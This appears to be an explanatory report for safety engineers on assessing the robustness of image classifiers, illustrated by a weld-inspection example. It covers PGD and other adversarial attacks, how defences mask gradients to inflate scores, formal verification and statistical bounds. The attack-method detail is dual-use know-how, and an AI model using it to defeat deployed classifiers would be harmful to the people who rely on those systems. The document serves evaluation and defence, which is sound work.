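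A trial should measure more than whether people can finish a test, because even specialists can get a plausible result and explain it wrongly. RichardWebster and Veenhuis ran YOLOv11 at 30 levels of haze, and its mAP fell almost linearly, reaching zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. They say the model detected objects near the bottom of the image the longest because a depth map placed the thickest haze at the horizon. But their code never passes a depth map to the haze function, and without one, NRTK treats the scene as flat. The model probably detected the nearer objects for longer because they were larger. A reader can find this mistake because the code is visible, whereas someone using a web form would have seen only a smooth curve.

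Their test with water droplets involves a similar hidden choice, because the result depends on where the droplets land. They advise repeating the test with several random starting values, though their own demonstration uses one. A simple interface could help without requiring the engineer to learn more about ML. It could run the repeats automatically, show the spread, display the altered images next to the curve, and withhold a pass result until the user has entered a reason for the threshold.

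## Can an engineer outside machine learning rely on an adversarial attack test?

A perturbation test applies a change the engineer chose, such as a blur of 2 pixels. In an adversarial attack test, the engineer only sets a limit on the change, and software searches for the worst input within that limit. At the weld factory, the limit might be 8 of the 255 grey levels per pixel, which is common in research. The software looks for a version of a cracked weld's photograph that the classifier labels as sound. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

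Searching for failures can reveal ones that random testing would almost never find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### How the search works

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

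xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the right answer, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The sign of the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and the attack changes the pixel in that direction by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 120, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. If brightening the pixel always increases the loss, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays at 128 however long the attack runs.

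The distance limit determines which images are permitted. The step size is how far each pixel moves at a time, so small steps may not get far enough and large ones may jump over a failure. The number of steps sets the length of the search. Many attacks start from several random points within the limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing classifiers, used three random starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the limit. A model got credit for an image only if it withstood the attacks from all three starts.

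PGD works much better than random noise because the small effects of its pixel changes add up instead of mostly cancelling out. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels that all affect the loss equally, some increasing it when they get brighter and others when they get darker. If noise moves each pixel up or down at random, the total effect is typically about √10,000 = 100 times that of one pixel. PGD moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss, so the total is 10,000 times the effect of one pixel, which is 100 times the effect of noise of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but the same adding up of small effects helps to explain why they are vulnerable.

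Engineers who can't access the inside of the model have to use query-only attacks. Some of these use the model's probabilities to estimate the gradient, and others use only the final label. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on common image tasks generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, while query-only attacks can easily need more than 100,000 queries. At 100 images per second, 100,000 queries take about 17 minutes per weld.

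A factory that bought its classifier could also train a similar model, attack it, and try the resulting images on the real classifier. This is a weak test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time.

### A failed attack may only be a poor search

If an attack finds a permitted image that fools the classifier, anyone can confirm the weakness by running the classifier on that image. If the attack finds nothing, either no such image exists or the search missed it. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy on the tested images.

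Testing more images doesn't solve this problem. The 95% confidence calculation for the blur test accounts for chance in the choice of images, but not for a search that misses adversarial examples. Running a weak attack on 10,000 images would give a precise estimate of that attack's success rate, which would be lower than a stronger attack's.

Researchers have often overestimated how well defences, which are methods meant to make models resist attacks, work when testing them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, even though nearly all had been tested by their developers with attacks tailored to them.

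One of these defences combined several classifiers, and its developers had tested it with only ten small steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues left the model alone and improved the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different kind of attack added | 5% |
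| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Accuracy stayed at 10% when the attack ran for more than 250 steps, so the search seemed complete. Only new starting points and a different attack showed that the model had no robustness at this limit.

### Hidden gradients and attacks on the wrong model

A score can also be too high because the gradient is useless. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down, and the gradient at one point is almost no help in predicting the loss a little further away. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

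Developers can also hide gradients by accident. The code for another defence calculated logarithms in a way that caused large rounding errors in the gradient. Removing the unnecessary calculations and strengthening the attack reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%.

Attacks also fail when they are not adapted to the whole component. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) examines a defence that compresses images as JPEGs before classifying them. Its developers could not calculate a gradient through the compression, so they attacked the model without it and then tried the altered images on the full system. In Pintor and colleagues' version of this test, the model kept 74% accuracy. When they included an approximation of the compression in the attack, accuracy fell to about 1%. If the weld camera's software compresses images, attacking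 the classifier alone could likewise make the component seem more robust than it is.

Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic warnings for such problems:

- The gradient is zero or the software cannot calculate it.
- The loss changes a lot when the image changes very slightly.
- The attack finds a successful image and then discards it.
- The loss is still improving when the attack stops.
- The altered images fool a substitute model but not the real one.
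- The attack fails even without a limit on the change.

The warnings were tried on seven defences whose original tests were known to be faulty, using 100 images for each. Accuracy under the original attacks was 32% to 85% for six of the defences and 95% for the seventh. Under the repaired attacks, it was 0% to 9%. Two sound tests triggered no warnings, including one of a model trained on attacked images, which kept 48% accuracy. Doing well under attack is therefore not enough to trigger a warning.

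The third warning is about a bug that users are unlikely to suspect. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in the four most-used Python libraries, including ART, returned the last image of the search even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. This affected a third of the images in one of the seven original tests.

### What counts as good practice now

AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is a common minimum. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one only queries the model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the search has converged, and the variety of its attacks. Fixed settings help an engineer outside ML because nobody can choose weak ones, deliberately or by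 mistake.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review and a testing tool, reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than previously reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. But AutoAttack can miss failures too. A more recent attack did better on 16 of 20 defended models. When Pintor and colleagues attacked the defence that keeps only the largest outputs, AutoAttack's two versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 28% and 35%, while their own repaired attack reduced it to 9%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting an attack to a defence cannot be fully automated.

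Hidden gradients are still a problem. Talluri cites a 2025 paper that found that TRADES, a well-established method for training robust models, can hide gradients at certain settings, such as some batch sizes and learning rates. An ML engineer could therefore hide gradients unintentionally through ordinary training decisions.

The choice of library also matters. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, scoring each by how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any of them found. AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% in its original code but only 26% in ART. No implementation scored 100%, which is a good reason to combine attacks.

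This result applies only to small photographs and the L1 norm, which is the sum of all the pixel changes. Under L∞, the largest change to any pixel, the scores were 97.5% and 77.5%. Each attack also had a fixed computing budget, which ART used up sooner because it defaulted to five random starts instead of one. With unlimited computing time, the gap might be much smaller. Still, an attack's name is not enough to identify the test. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn against relying on ready-made attacks without validating them, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work. Owotogbe and colleagues add that a test with outdated attacks can give a false sense of security.

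### Checks an engineer can demand

Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes several checks that require no knowledge of how the model works:

| Ask for | What should happen | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Results at increasing limits | Attacks succeed more often as the limit rises | The attack is faulty |
| An attack with no limit | Nearly every image fools the model | The attack is faulty or stuck |
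| Twice as many steps | The result hardly changes | The search stopped too early |
| A query-only attack and random noise | They find almost nothing that the gradient attack missed | The gradient is hidden |
| The same attack on a similar model without the defence | The attack succeeds easily | The attack or its set-up is faulty |

An attack with no limit on how far it can change each pixel must succeed, because it could replace the photograph of a cracked weld with one of a sound weld. Even a limit of half the brightness range is enough to turn every image plain grey. For the defence with the rounding errors, the developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit on a ten-class task, where a model that sees only grey should get about 10%. They took the fall in accuracy as evidence that they had not hidden the gradient, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

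The factory should do these checks separately for defective welds, because a classifier that labelled every grey image as sound would still be right 98.6% of the time.

When a team uses several attacks, it should count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on 30 of 100 cracked welds, and a query-only attack fools it on 12, including eight that PGD missed. The classifier has failed on 38 welds. The eight extra failures also suggest that PGD's gradient is unreliable, so the true number may be higher.

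The engineer should also ask for the accuracy on unaltered images, the attack's settings and the software version, and confirm that the attack covered the camera's image processing. A graph showing that the attack's search has settled is useful, but it does not measure robustness. Durgule found that average loss followed similar curves in models with substantially different robust accuracy.

An engineer can use these checks to reject a test, but passing them doesn't justify trusting a high score. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. An engineer outside ML therefore still needs a specialist who has studied the particular model and tried hard to break it. In the research reviewed, Talluri found no studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports, so it is unclear how well engineers would apply the checks.

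### When does a safety engineer need an attack test?

The clearest case for an attack test is a system that someone has a reason to attack and a way to reach. PGD changes pixel values directly, and at the weld factory, a person who could do that between the camera and the classifier could probably change the classifier's answer instead. An attacker would more realistically mark the metal or tamper with the lamp. Ben Braiek and Khomh similarly distinguish between slightly distorting the pixels and putting on sunglasses in face recognition. HEART groups its attacks in a way that helps engineers find the physical ones.

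Many practitioners doubt that such attackers exist. *Ares* (2022) quotes a reaction from an earlier survey of organisations, that the subject "looks futuristic". Carlini and colleagues themselves note that attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

They accept that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This argument is convincing if the real attacker can do everything PGD can and more. It is less convincing if the attacker has a paint marker and can make large changes to the weld but can't adjust thousands of pixels separately by a few grey levels.

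Carlini and colleagues also see attacks as a way to test the worst case when there is no attacker. If a determined adversary can't make a system fail, random disturbances probably won't either. But this argument applies only when the attack fails, and it may fail only because it searched poorly. When an attack succeeds, it may have found a pattern that vibration or dirt would never produce. An ordinary model will usually fail under attack anyway. The undefended model in Pintor and colleagues' tests fell to 0% accuracy, which is very weak evidence of how it would perform on a production line.

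For natural robustness, searching for the worst case among changes that can really happen is more useful. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying many rotations and shifts of each image. This method doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients can't distort its results. The weld factory could combine five levels of blur up to 2 pixels, 21 rotations between −10 and 10 degrees, and 121 camera positions to make 12,705 versions of each image. At 100 images per second, testing 200 defective welds would take about seven hours.

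Each failure would then be a combination that the production line could produce, and a systems engineer could judge how likely it is. The search could still miss failures between the tested settings, which only a proof could rule out. It would also need its own pass limit, because it counts a weld as a failure if the classifier gets even one of its 12,705 versions wrong. That is much stricter than the weld requirement, which limits the average loss at each level of blur.

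*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that models trained on attacked images still withstand strong attacks, but tend to be less accurate on normal images and aren't protected against other kinds of attack. If nobody is likely to attack the weld line, a classifier that resists PGD but misses more cracks in ordinary photographs would make the factory's cars less safe.

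## When can robustness be proved or statistically bounded?

An attack can miss a failure, and so can a search through thousands of blurs and rotations if the failure lies between two of the settings tested. Formal verification can rule out such failures, one image at a time. The engineer specifies a region of inputs, such as every image within 2 grey levels per pixel of a photograph of a cracked weld, and a forbidden output, such as the label "sound". A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

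If the photograph has 10,000 pixels, the region contains up to 5^10,000 images, too many to test one by one. A verifier instead calculates with ranges of values at once.

### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

The method is easiest to follow on a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
score = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose a positive score means "defective", and the input (1, 0.5) is defective. For this input, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and the score is 1.

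If each input changes by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest possible h₂ is 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7. The score is therefore at least 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, which proves that it stays positive everywhere in the region.

For changes of up to 0.25, the same calculation gives a smallest h₁ of 0.75 and a largest h₂ of 1, so the lower bound is −0.25. This negative bound doesn't prove that the network fails, because interval bounds treat the two neurons separately and so include a combination that can't happen. The smallest h₁ occurs only when x₁ is 0.75, and the largest h₂ occurs only when x₁ is 1.25.

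A verifier can avoid this by keeping the formulas instead of only the ranges. Both neurons' inputs are non-negative throughout this region, so ReLU changes nothing and the score simplifies to x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. Its true minimum is 0.25, at (0.75, 0.75), so the network is robust in this region.

### Tighter bounds and case splitting

The verifier can also divide the region. Interval bounds prove the result for changes of up to 0.25 if the verifier splits the range of x₁ into 0.75 to 0.875, 0.875 to 1, and 1 to 1.25. The lower bounds for these pieces are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25. This works well with two inputs, but halving the range of each of 10,000 pixels would create 2^10,000 pieces.

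Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split on neurons instead. For changes of up to 0.32, the input to h₂ ranges from −0.14 to 1.14, so ReLU sometimes replaces it with zero and no single formula is exact. A verifier can first replace ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it in this range, which is about 0.89 × (z + 0.14) for an input z. This gives a lower bound of −0.03, which is still slightly too low to prove robustness.

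The verifier then checks two cases. If the input to h₂ is negative, h₂ is zero and the score is at least 0.54. If it isn't negative, the score is again x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, which is at least 0.04. Both lower bounds are positive, so the proof is complete.

| Largest change | Interval bound | Straight-line bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.32 | −0.60 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
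| 0.35 | −0.75 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

In the last row the network actually fails, for example at (0.65, 0.85). Interval bounds prove robustness only for changes below 0.2, although the network is robust to changes of up to one third.

In case splitting, each neuron that ReLU might or might not switch off can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can create about a million. Verifiers save time by computing a bound for each case and dropping the case as soon as the bound is positive, a strategy called branch and bound. Proof time depends heavily on the size of the region, because in a larger region more neurons could be either on or off.

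### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the best public comparison of verification tools, an annual competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. A solution can be a proof or a counterexample, and 1,182 of the tool's solutions were counterexamples.

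The networks included fully connected ones, convolutional ones (the usual type for images) and small transformers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the groups:

| Networks | Parameters | Time per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | about 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
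| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with simplified weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network but left more than a third unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the largest network's problems changed only one pixel. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign problems.

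The share of problems solved also doesn't predict how well a verifier would do on a factory's own classifier. The teams that proposed the problems often removed easy ones, each tool's developers chose its settings, and the competition gave α,β-CROWN a graphics processor.

One entry, SuperSimple, is more relevant to engineers outside ML. It runs a PGD attack and then calculates linear bounds, without splitting cases. Its developer meant it partly to show what non-expert practitioners could achieve without specialised software or large computers. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. It proved none of the 100-class image problems, partly because the organisers of that group had removed images that a basic version of its method could verify.

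Building a verifier seems to be becoming much easier. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, took its developers two months to write with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that a specialist had trained to make proofs easier. On a ten-class task, one classified 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% of the images would still be classified correctly after changes of up to 8 grey levels. With a limit of 2 levels, a similar classifier was correct on 83.5% of images and provably so under such changes on 66.0%. A factory would have to decide whether such a guarantee is worth the additional mistakes on ordinary welds.

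Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the share of images proved robust is a lower bound. For a wider version of the second classifier, α,β-CROWN proved 60.3% of the test images robust and ran out of time on another 14.3%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. The classifier's worst-case accuracy on the test images is therefore between about 60% and 75%.

### Verifiers make mistakes

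A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it is faulty. In the competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. Agate made 955 of these errors, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. The other seven tools made 180 in total, including 94 by NeuralSAT and one by α,β-CROWN.

Errors can also go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answers to most of the problems. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The competition results can't show which is true, because the makers of these problems had mostly removed images with known counterexamples.

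*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents networks whose robustness follows from their design. In one design, the inputs to two neurons always add up to the same positive number, so at least one neuron is always active and the network always gives the right answer. A verifier that treats the neurons separately has to consider the impossible case in which both are inactive.

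They ran five verifiers on 225 such problems, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported a failure | No answer or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

For 22 of the problems, the evidence of robustness is a numerical search rather than a proof, but none of the eight wrong answers was on one of these problems. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to rounding. For example, some verifiers failed when the region extended 99.9% of the way to the nearest real failure.

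These eight errors were false alarms, which waste time but don't make a product less safe. A separate test on networks with real failures found a more dangerous error. When a classifier can give several wrong answers, a verifier has to rule out all of them. One verifier, which the researchers don't name, could return only the result for the last wrong answer it checked. It would then report the network as safe if that answer was impossible, even when an earlier one was possible. The developers have since fixed the bug.

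In the weld factory, a classifier that can answer "sound", "defective" or "unknown" could have triggered this bug if both wrong answers were forbidden. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it, but there is no equally simple check for a proof, so it makes sense to run a second, independently written verifier and to attack some of the images that the first one proved robust. Ladner and colleagues want the competition eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

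Rounding causes a further problem after deployment, because many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, while the processor on the production line rounds every result. The competition's organisers found that counterexamples very close to the boundary could change from valid to invalid depending on the details of the calculation. The factory can allow for this by requiring the score to stay above a small positive number instead of zero, and by repeating the assessment on the converted model.

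### What the engineer has to supply

A verifier needs the network, the input region and the forbidden outputs. In the competition, the network is an ONNX file, and the region and forbidden outputs are written in VNN-LIB, a text format for limits on inputs and outputs. The ML engineer can export the network, but the systems engineer should justify the region and the safety engineer should choose the forbidden outputs.

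A VNN-LIB file describes the failure instead of the requirement, which can confuse newcomers. To prove that the score of the two-neuron network stays positive, an engineer has to write that it is zero or less. The result "unsat" then means that no allowed input produces such a score, so the network is robust. "Sat" means that the verifier has found a failure, but it is easily misread as "satisfied".

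A mismatch in pixel ranges can produce a worthless proof, just as it can spoil an attack test. If the network takes values from 0 to 255 and the engineer enters a limit of 2 grey levels as 2/255 (about 0.008), the region being verified contains almost nothing except the original image, and the verifier will probably return a proof within seconds. The engineer should therefore ask for the region to be stated in grey levels, and for an example image from its edge.

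As with an attack test, either the network file has to include the camera's image processing, or the region has to describe the images after that processing.

Even a correct proof covers only images close to one photograph. If the factory obtains proofs for 190 of 200 defective welds, it still has to allow for sampling error when it estimates the share of future defective welds for which it could obtain a proof.

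### Why a distance in pixels may not match a vibration

Most verification problems for images limit the change to each pixel separately. This simplifies the calculation but is poorly suited to blur, the hazard in the weld factory. Suppose a weld's edge separates a dark area from one that is 200 grey levels brighter. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels changes the pixels next to the edge by about 80 levels. To include the blurred image, the limit must therefore be at least that large, about ten times the limit of 8 levels that is common in research.

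That region would also contain many images that vibration could not produce, including some in which a faint crack has vanished, so no classifier could be right on all of them. But a proof for 2 grey levels would not cover the blur that matters to the factory.

The MetaRoom competition problems test whether a classifier gives the same answer for images of indoor scenes when the camera moves or turns slightly. The organisers calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier has to cover every combination of these values. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems, but movements were as small as 0.01 millimetres. The vibration in the weld example is ten times larger, although the scenes are too different for a direct comparison.

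The alternative is to put the physical change into the network. Another group of problems joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the digits. The verifier works with a few numbers that control the slant instead of arbitrary changes to each pixel. Six tools solved all 72 problems. The factory could do something similar with the blur's width, but the proof would apply to real vibration only if the simulated blur were realistic.

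Proofs are easier to connect to a hazard when the inputs are already physical measurements. EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined proofs for learned components in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023). Collins also supplied the competition with a related set of problems, in which three networks use sensor readings taken over time to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last.

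Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of requirement for these networks. Robustness requirements limit how much the estimate may change when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity requirements specify which way the estimate should move. For example, it shouldn't rise when a reading shows more wear. "If-then" requirements limit the estimate to a certain range when the readings lie in certain ranges.

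A maintenance engineer could write all three without knowing how the networks work. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, and each reported 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A script had generated many of the requirements around random points, and some of the changes were large, so the counterexamples don't show that the networks are unsafe. An engineer would have to judge whether the readings in a counterexample could occur together. Still, proofs are probably most useful today for components like this one, because the networks have at most 262,000 parameters and the regions have a physical meaning.

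### Estimating the probability of failure inside a region

If a proof takes too long, the engineer can estimate the probability that a random input from the region causes a failure. The simplest way is to run the model on randomly drawn inputs. If none of n inputs causes a failure, that probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, the same rule that applied to missed defects.

The two-neuron network shows how a statistical bound differs from a proof. For changes of up to 0.35, it fails in about 0.13% of the region. A test with 1,000 random inputs has a 28% chance of finding no failure, and the engineer would conclude that the failure probability is below 0.3%. That conclusion is correct, but the network still fails on some inputs, and a verifier would find one.

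Showing that a failure probability is very small takes many samples. To show that fewer than one input in a million fails, the engineer needs about 3 million runs without a failure, which takes more than eight hours per weld at 100 images per second. ISO/IEC (2025) describes a faster technique, multi-level splitting, in its draft standard on statistical methods. This technique works toward the rare failures in stages.

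For example, a program could draw 1,000 versions of a weld image and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. It would then make small random changes to these to produce 1,000 new versions, none scoring higher than the highest score it kept, and repeat. If a tenth of the versions pass each of six stages, and the last stage reaches real failures, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes thousands of runs instead of millions. But the program can miss a small, isolated group of failures if the images around it have high scores.

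Such methods don't give the guarantees of a proof, as ISO/IEC acknowledges. A finite sample can reach any part of the input space but can't cover all of it, so ISO/IEC overstates what these methods can do when it says they can explore the entire space.

The estimate also depends on how the program draws the inputs. If it changes every pixel independently, a model can have a tiny probability of failure and still be easy to attack. Nor is the result a failure rate for the production line, where vibration doesn't change pixels independently. Sampling is more informative when the program varies physical quantities, such as the blur's width and the camera's position, and draws each value as often as it occurs on the line.

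Some of the draft's statistical measures don't estimate a probability of failure. One measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers, and the draft treats confident answers as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence, since a classifier that labels every weld as sound with 99.9% confidence would score very well on this measure. The draft sensibly warns engineers to use two other measures only to compare models.

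### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its overview, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report that divides the methods into three groups. Statistical methods check whether performance meets a target, such as a maximum number of defective units. Formal methods check whether a property can be proved throughout the conditions of use. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. The report recommends combining the three because each covers only part of robustness.

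Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, covers formal methods. It defines four kinds of property:

- Stability means that the output stays the same, for example that a weld keeps its label.
- Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves, as with an estimate of remaining life.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influenced the output, such as whether the classifier looked at the weld or at the background.
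- Reachability concerns whether a system that the network controls can enter a given set of states, such as a collision.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. By June 2026, ISO/IEC had registered it as a final draft for formal approval, the stage before publication.

The December 2025 draft of Part 3 would require teams to define thresholds before the assessment. Otherwise, a team may later base a threshold on the model's measured performance, which makes it easy to meet. The draft would also require teams to test meaningful combinations of perturbations and to check the model again after deployment, with data from actual use.

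The draft also counts a model as robust if the measured drop in performance is below the threshold, with no margin for chance. The weld classifier, with its measured drop of 2.6 points, would therefore pass the 3-point limit. Part 1 is stricter and calls for an appropriate statistical test before anyone decides whether a model is robust enough.

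## What does a component's result say about the safety of the whole system?

Suppose the factory improves its weld classifier until it passes the blur test. The plant manager still can't use that result to predict how many cracked welds will leave the factory each year, because the test measures robustness to blur rather than the classifier's failure rate in use.

The score measures how the classifier performs on blurred images. The failure rate also depends on how often images are blurred, how often the classifier is wrong on sharp images, and how many welds the line makes. Two factories could run the same classifier and have very different failure rates because one has a steadier camera mount. A wrong label harms someone only if the rest of the system lets the weld through.

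### The same classifier in two patterns of use

An operational profile states how often each operating condition occurs in real use. Suppose the weld images come in three kinds:

| Condition | Share of images | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Blurred | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Dirty lens | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| All images | 100% | | 1.7% |

The overall error rate is the sum of the last column, 1.7%. Dirty-lens images make up only 2% of use but account for almost a quarter of the errors.

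Now suppose the camera mount works loose and the staff clean the lens less often, so the shares become 75%, 20% and 5%. The overall error rate rises to 0.75% + 1% + 1% = 2.75%. The same model now makes over 60% more errors, but repeating the blur test would give the same result.

The overall error rate rises by 0.04 percentage points if 1% of all images change from clean to blurred, and by 0.19 points if they change from clean to dirty-lens. The data engineer should therefore measure most carefully how often the lens is dirty.

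The classifier can also have a low average error rate but miss too many defects on some days. If these error rates apply to the 140 defective welds that the line makes each day, then at 1.7% the classifier misses about 2.4 of them a day, well below the seven that the later checks can catch. But if the lens is dirty for one whole day in 50, instead of for a few minutes every day, the classifier misses about 28 on that day.

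### Dong and colleagues' reliability model

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same weighted sum, but they divide the possible inputs into many small cells instead of three conditions. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate inside that cell, the probability of a wrong answer is

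λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

They estimate it in four steps:

1. They make the cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. To choose the size, they find the smallest distance between two collected examples with different labels.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small hill over each collected example and adds up the hills, so the estimate is high where examples are crowded together.
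3. They run the model on random inputs from each cell to estimate its error rate there.
4. They multiply, add, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues' main illustration is a challenge set by the train maker Siemens Mobility. A model has to label points in a square, and these points could represent red and green traffic lights. The assessor has to give an upper bound on the chance that the model mislabels the next point. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide.

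Photographs would need far too many cells, since each image in one case study consists of almost 200,000 numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress each image into eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from these, and tested a random selection of cells around real images.

### Estimates that disagree with ordinary tests

The results look precise, but many of them differ greatly from the error rate on ordinary test data:

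| Task | Ordinary test error | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits, trained on attacked images | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| Small photographs | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, trained on attacked images | 16.28% | 9.7% |

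If the test data represent real use, ordinary test error estimates the same probability without any cells. A safety engineer shouldn't accept 0.05% for a classifier that got 2.35% of its test images wrong until someone explains the difference. Dong and colleagues attribute part of it to a very uneven operational profile, in which a few kinds of digit count for much more than the rest, but that profile would then need its own evidence.

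For the points, the most likely explanation is how the method treats cells that contain no examples. Nobody knows the right label there, so the method uses the model's most common answer. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the calculation counts it as right. This fits the results, since the estimate is about a tenth of the test error when data are sparse and about two thirds when they are dense.

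The method has a different problem with the photographs. It assumes that every input inside a cell is equally likely, which in practice means adding random noise of up to about 25 grey levels to each pixel. The ordinary model makes many errors on images with this noise. Training on attacked images lowers the estimated error from 31.5% to 9.7%, but it almost doubles the errors on unaltered photographs. If a factory's camera images have blur and dirt but little noise of this kind, the method could lead engineers to choose the worse model.

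The upper bounds may also be too low. For the Siemens points, Dong and colleagues give an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.0088, and an engineer can check this without knowing any ML. Either they forgot the square root or the column labelled variance holds standard deviations.

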